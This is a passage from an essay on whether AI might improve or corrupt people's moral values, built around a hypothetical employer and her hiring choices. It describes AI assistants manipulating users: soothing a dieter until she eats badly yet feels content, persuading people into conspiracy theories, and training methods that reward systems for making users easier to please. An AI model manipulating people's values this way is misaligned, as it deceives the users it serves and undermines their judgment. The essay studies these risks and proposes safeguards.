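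Whether real training would go this way depends on whether it is easier to make an AI more convincing or more often right. Some evidence from questions with factual answers is discouraging. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,724 people in which a model could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as effectively as it could lower it. If being right doesn't make an AI more persuasive about conspiracies, it is hard to see why it would in ethics, where mistakes are harder to expose. More encouragingly, the model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. Such a rule makes an AI more persuasive when it is right than when it is wrong, which is what we should want. But the rule relies on checking facts, and nobody can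 check a moral claim, such as how much Marta owes her nephew, in the same way.

Dickens suggests using AI for formal proof, the part of moral philosophy that people can check. A proof can show that several attractive principles can't all be true, but not which of them to give up. When Dickens asked Claude for three new proofs, one was somewhat interesting and two were not. A commenter on the post reported that models were surprisingly bad at formal philosophy given how good they had become at mathematics.

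Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan comes from Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. Developers would build several AIs that reason in different ways, test them on checkable questions in fields such as science and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about ethics. This avoids rewarding an AI for pleasing its judges. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an AI could weigh evidence very well and still start from bad moral assumptions. The plan would therefore be a good way to reject careless AIs, but a less reliable way to confirm that the rest are right about morality.

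### Wei Dai's worry about well-meaning AI

An AI might also corrupt people's values while trying to help them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, compares human values to a machine-learning system. An image classifier that is reliable on ordinary photographs can mistake a panda for a gibbon after changes to the photograph that are too small for a person to see. Dai suspects that people's values likewise lead to sensible judgments in a limited range of familiar situations and strange ones outside it.

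A helpful AI could push people out of that range by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt. It could also search for whatever they liked best and find pastimes they couldn't resist. Or it could answer a sincere request for moral guidance with an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

Suppose Marta's AI learns to predict which applicants will fall seriously ill within ten years. She has always thought it fair to choose the person who will do the job best, and unfair to hold an illness against anyone. Those standards rarely conflicted before anyone could make such predictions, but they can now conflict whenever she hires. If she gets used to rejecting people for illnesses they don't have yet, her idea of fairness may change without anyone having argued against it.

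Explicit reasoning has helped people adapt to things their ancestors didn't have, such as factories, courts and contraception. But they usually had decades to adapt, and AI might bring many such changes at once.

In the discussion under Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is more hopeful. He argues that people overseeing an AI can tell it they worry about their values drifting, and an obedient AI will then take care. It could put off any question that might corrupt them until it had helped them work out what corruption is. Dai replies that an AI could try to be careful but lack the know-how. A cautious AI would have to keep asking people what they want, and the questions themselves might change their values. Companies competing for customers might also sell AI that simply does what users ask.

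Dai prefers two other approaches. One is to understand philosophical reasoning well enough that an AI can distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Dai says in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require this understanding, which could take at least several decades to develop. The other approach is to build AI around an idealised model of human judgment, so that the AI could later undo any damage to real people's judgment.

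*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* disagrees, arguing that philosophy and science use much the same methods, so an AI that can do one should be able to do the other. The methods do overlap, but moral philosophers may lack the experiments that sooner or later contradict a scientist's persuasive, false theory.

### Four tests that a bad change can pass

Perhaps people could recognise a good change by how it came about, even if they couldn't be sure which values were right. Four obvious tests are whether the person wanted the change beforehand, whether they approve of it afterwards, whether reasons they could inspect brought it about, and whether they would have reached the same conclusion if they had heard the arguments in a different order.

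Consenting to a change in advance doesn't show that the change is an improvement, because people can want to become worse. A soldier might ask an AI to remove his sympathy for enemy civilians, understand exactly what he was asking for, and get it. Requiring advance consent, as doctors do before they operate, would also rule out many improvements. The Quaker slave owners whom John Woolman visited, for example, had not asked him to change their views on slavery.

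A person's approval after their values change is no safer a test of whether those values improved. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. People can also regret a change for the better, as when a whistleblower who loses his job and his friends wishes he had never developed a conscience.

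*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a stricter standard, under which people would have to endorse the change after reflection and further deliberation. That would probably have helped Alice. But someone has to decide how much reflection is enough and who may take part in it. If Alice reflects with the same assistant, she may only become more content.

Reasons that people can inspect may still lead them astray. Marta would happily choose her nephew over a stranger who scored one point higher on a 100-point test, because one point hardly matters. Her AI then tells her that a single extra point can never turn a reasonable choice into an unreasonable one. If she accepts that and repeats the step 59 times, she will choose her nephew over someone who scored 60 points higher. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning for more than two thousand years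 and still disagree about which step is wrong, so Marta could inspect it carefully without finding the flaw. People's values can also improve without any argument, as when a man becomes kinder after nursing his dying father.

A change in someone's values is more suspect if it depends on the order in which an AI presented its arguments rather than on the arguments themselves. Ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and an AI that knew someone well might pick the one most likely to persuade them. Nobody can make that person forget the conversation, but researchers could give the same arguments to many people in random orders and see whether their conclusions differed. Matching conclusions would not show that the AI had improved people's values, because if all ten arguments favoured the same side, people might well reach the same conclusion in every order. Different conclusions would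 not prove corruption either, because some good arguments depend on people understanding one idea before they can follow the next.

Even a change that passes all four tests can be bad. For example, a devout slave owner in 1750 might begin to doubt that slavery is right and ask his minister to settle his doubts. The minister shows him passages from the Bible, which he can read for himself. Every book he trusts agrees with the minister, so he would reach the same conclusion whatever order he read them in, and afterwards he is grateful. His doubts were right, but he has lost them through a process that seems legitimate. The tests can detect some kinds of manipulation, but not a mistake that everyone involved already shares.

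### Ten points now or twelve later?

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules an AI could follow when the people it serves might change, and found faults in all of them. Marta's choice shows how the rules differ. She can keep favouring her family, or let an AI talk her into hiring impartially. By her present values, each year of favouring her family scores 10 and each year of impartial hiring scores 4. By the values she would have after the change, each year of impartial hiring scores 12. In this example, her values would not change without the AI, and if they change, she spends the first year hiring impartially while still holding her old values.

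| The AI should go by | Carrying on compared with changing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Her values at the start | 10 and 4 a year | Carry on |
| Her values at the end | 10 and 12 a year | Change |
| Her values at each moment, over n years | 10n and 12n − 8 in total | Carry on for up to 3 years, change for 5 or more |
| Her values now, looking only one year ahead | 10 and 4 | Carry on |
| The values she would have had without the AI | 10 and 4 a year | Carry on |
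| Her values at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Changing is forbidden | Carry on |
| One set of values that someone has declared correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Every set of values, with a change allowed only if none rates it worse than doing nothing | Her present values rate it worse, 4 against 10 | Carry on |

Under the third rule, changing scores 4 in the first year, because she still has her old values, and 12 in every year after that. Over n years that adds up to 4 + 12(n − 1), or 12n − 8, while carrying on scores 10n. The totals are equal at four years, and at five years changing scores 52 and carrying on scores 50. So an AI that plans further ahead has more reason to change her, even though she dislikes the idea just as much.

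Under five of the eight rules, Marta should carry on, but a majority doesn't settle the question, and the scores leave out most of what matters. The same scores could describe Bob, an example from Carroll and colleagues, whose AI can turn him into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate now and love later. They could also describe one of the slave owners whom Woolman persuaded. Any rule that uses only these scores must treat the two men alike. Going by people's final values would free the slaves but ruin Bob, while allowing only the changes that no set of values rates worse would protect Bob but leave the slave owner as he was. The scores also leave out the enslaved people, just as Marta's leave out the stranger who didn't get the job.

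An AI that sticks to someone's original values can make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that followed his original values would push him to become a poet and remain one.

AI companies can't avoid this problem by refusing to choose a rule, because their training methods already resemble some of the possible rules. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommendation system to maximise clicks amounts to judging each moment by the user's values at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings is closer to using their final values, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. Both methods can reward a system for changing people so that they are easier to please.

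Edelman and colleagues think the problem comes from describing values as scores or rankings. A ranking can show that a society once preferred slavery and later preferred freedom, but not why, so moral progress looks no different from a change in fashion. They want AI to represent people's reasons as well, such as the idea that everyone has equal dignity. This would help distinguish the slave owner, who has learned to see other people's suffering, from Bob, who has learned to see plots. But someone would still have to judge which reasons are good, and the researchers describe most of this work as theoretical so far.

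### Choosing to become someone else

The calculation also assumes that Marta can know what her new values would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts people can know this about the biggest changes in their lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. An experience like this teaches you something you could not have learned any other way, and also changes what you want. Paul thinks having a child can be like this.

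The friends' enthusiasm is evidence about how it feels to be a vampire, but they would be just as enthusiastic whether the bite had improved their values or corrupted them. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to have a child, but a poor way to decide whether to become a vampire, because it ignores the harm to the people whose blood vampires drink.

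Marta might hope to settle the matter by asking what she would value if she knew all the facts and had unlimited time to think. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that a person's true values are the ones they would hold under those conditions. The view is attractive because most people would like to act on a wiser version of their own values rather than on whatever they feel today.

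There are many ways to make someone wiser, and they may lead to different values. One idealised version of Marta might spend a thousand years reading philosophy, and another might spend it living among people who had lost jobs because of nepotism. If they disagreed, the real Marta could only use her current values to choose between them. An improved version of her might also seem so alien that she saw no reason to obey it. Carlsmith concludes that people can learn a lot by imagining their idealised selves, but that at some point they have to decide for themselves what to stand for.

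If he is right, no AI could calculate Marta's true values for her. It could still tell her where the different versions of her agreed. If every sensible way of reflecting led her away from nepotism, that would be much better evidence than a single conversation that did.

### Which safeguards would help?

Marta could ask a second AI to argue against the first. This should work well if the first AI misled her by leaving things out, because a second AI with access to the same staff records can show her what was missing. It is less likely to help her judge which argument is better. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models could keep up a persuasive debate without showing that they understood the quality of the arguments, though people were more critical when they knew or suspected that they were dealing with an AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be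 extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that people would have strong incentives to believe what an AI told them.

Two advisers may also not be independent. *Sophistry on steroids?* warns that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the arguments everyone uses to discuss moral and political questions. If one company supplied both of Marta's advisers, they might debate each other without ever raising the objection she most needed to hear.

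An easier test is to wait and see whether the change lasts. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions wore off within about ten months, so people who waited before acting would have avoided much of it. Marta could likewise wait a few months before rewriting her hiring policy, and avoid discussing it with the AI in the meantime. But the effect of a good argument can also fade, and a bad habit can last for life, so a change that lasts isn't necessarily an improvement. Delay can also harm other people. Parliament banned the slave trade 26 years before it passed a law against slavery itself, and people remained enslaved during those years.

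Another safeguard is to keep changes reversible. The philosopher Will MacAskill argued for this in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, warning that locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future could also lock in errors we can't yet see. Costello and colleagues found that a corrective conversation could undo a conspiracy belief that an AI had just instilled in someone, so some changes are easy to reverse if someone tries.

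But the person who has changed may not want to change back. If Bob had a button that restored his old opinions, he would never press it once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Reversal therefore has to happen by default, or someone else has to be able to start it. Marta could adopt her new policy for one year, after which the old one would return unless she and her foreman both agreed to keep the new one. This protects the firm better than it protects Marta, because any change in her character would remain after the policy expired.

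The foreman's view is useful because he has not been talking to the AI. Because of the bias blind spot, outsiders may notice a change for the worse that Marta would miss. She could also give them her hiring decisions from before and after the conversations, with the dates removed, and ask which set was fairer.

People who have not been persuaded still hold the old values, so they could mistake an improvement for corruption. Most of the slave owners around Woolman's converts would have thought the converts corrupted. A panel of observers therefore needs people with different interests, including some whom the old values harmed. In Marta's case, the panel would include both her relatives and the applicants who lost jobs to them.

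It would also help to ask the panel questions that people with different values can answer in the same way. Are Marta's beliefs about her applicants more accurate than before? Does she apply the same rule to her own nephew and to a rival's? Can she still explain her old view well enough that someone who holds it would recognise it? Bad answers would be a strong warning, because people manipulated by an AI would often have picked up false beliefs or a double standard. Even if the answers were good, her values might not have improved, since a consistent and well-informed person can be cruel.

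All of this requires some people whom the AI has not influenced. If nearly everyone consulted the same AI from childhood, no panel could judge its influence from outside. A government that wanted to introduce an AI tutor in moral education could start with randomly chosen schools and make the others wait several years. The children in the waiting schools could then serve as a comparison group, and their parents and teachers as observers.
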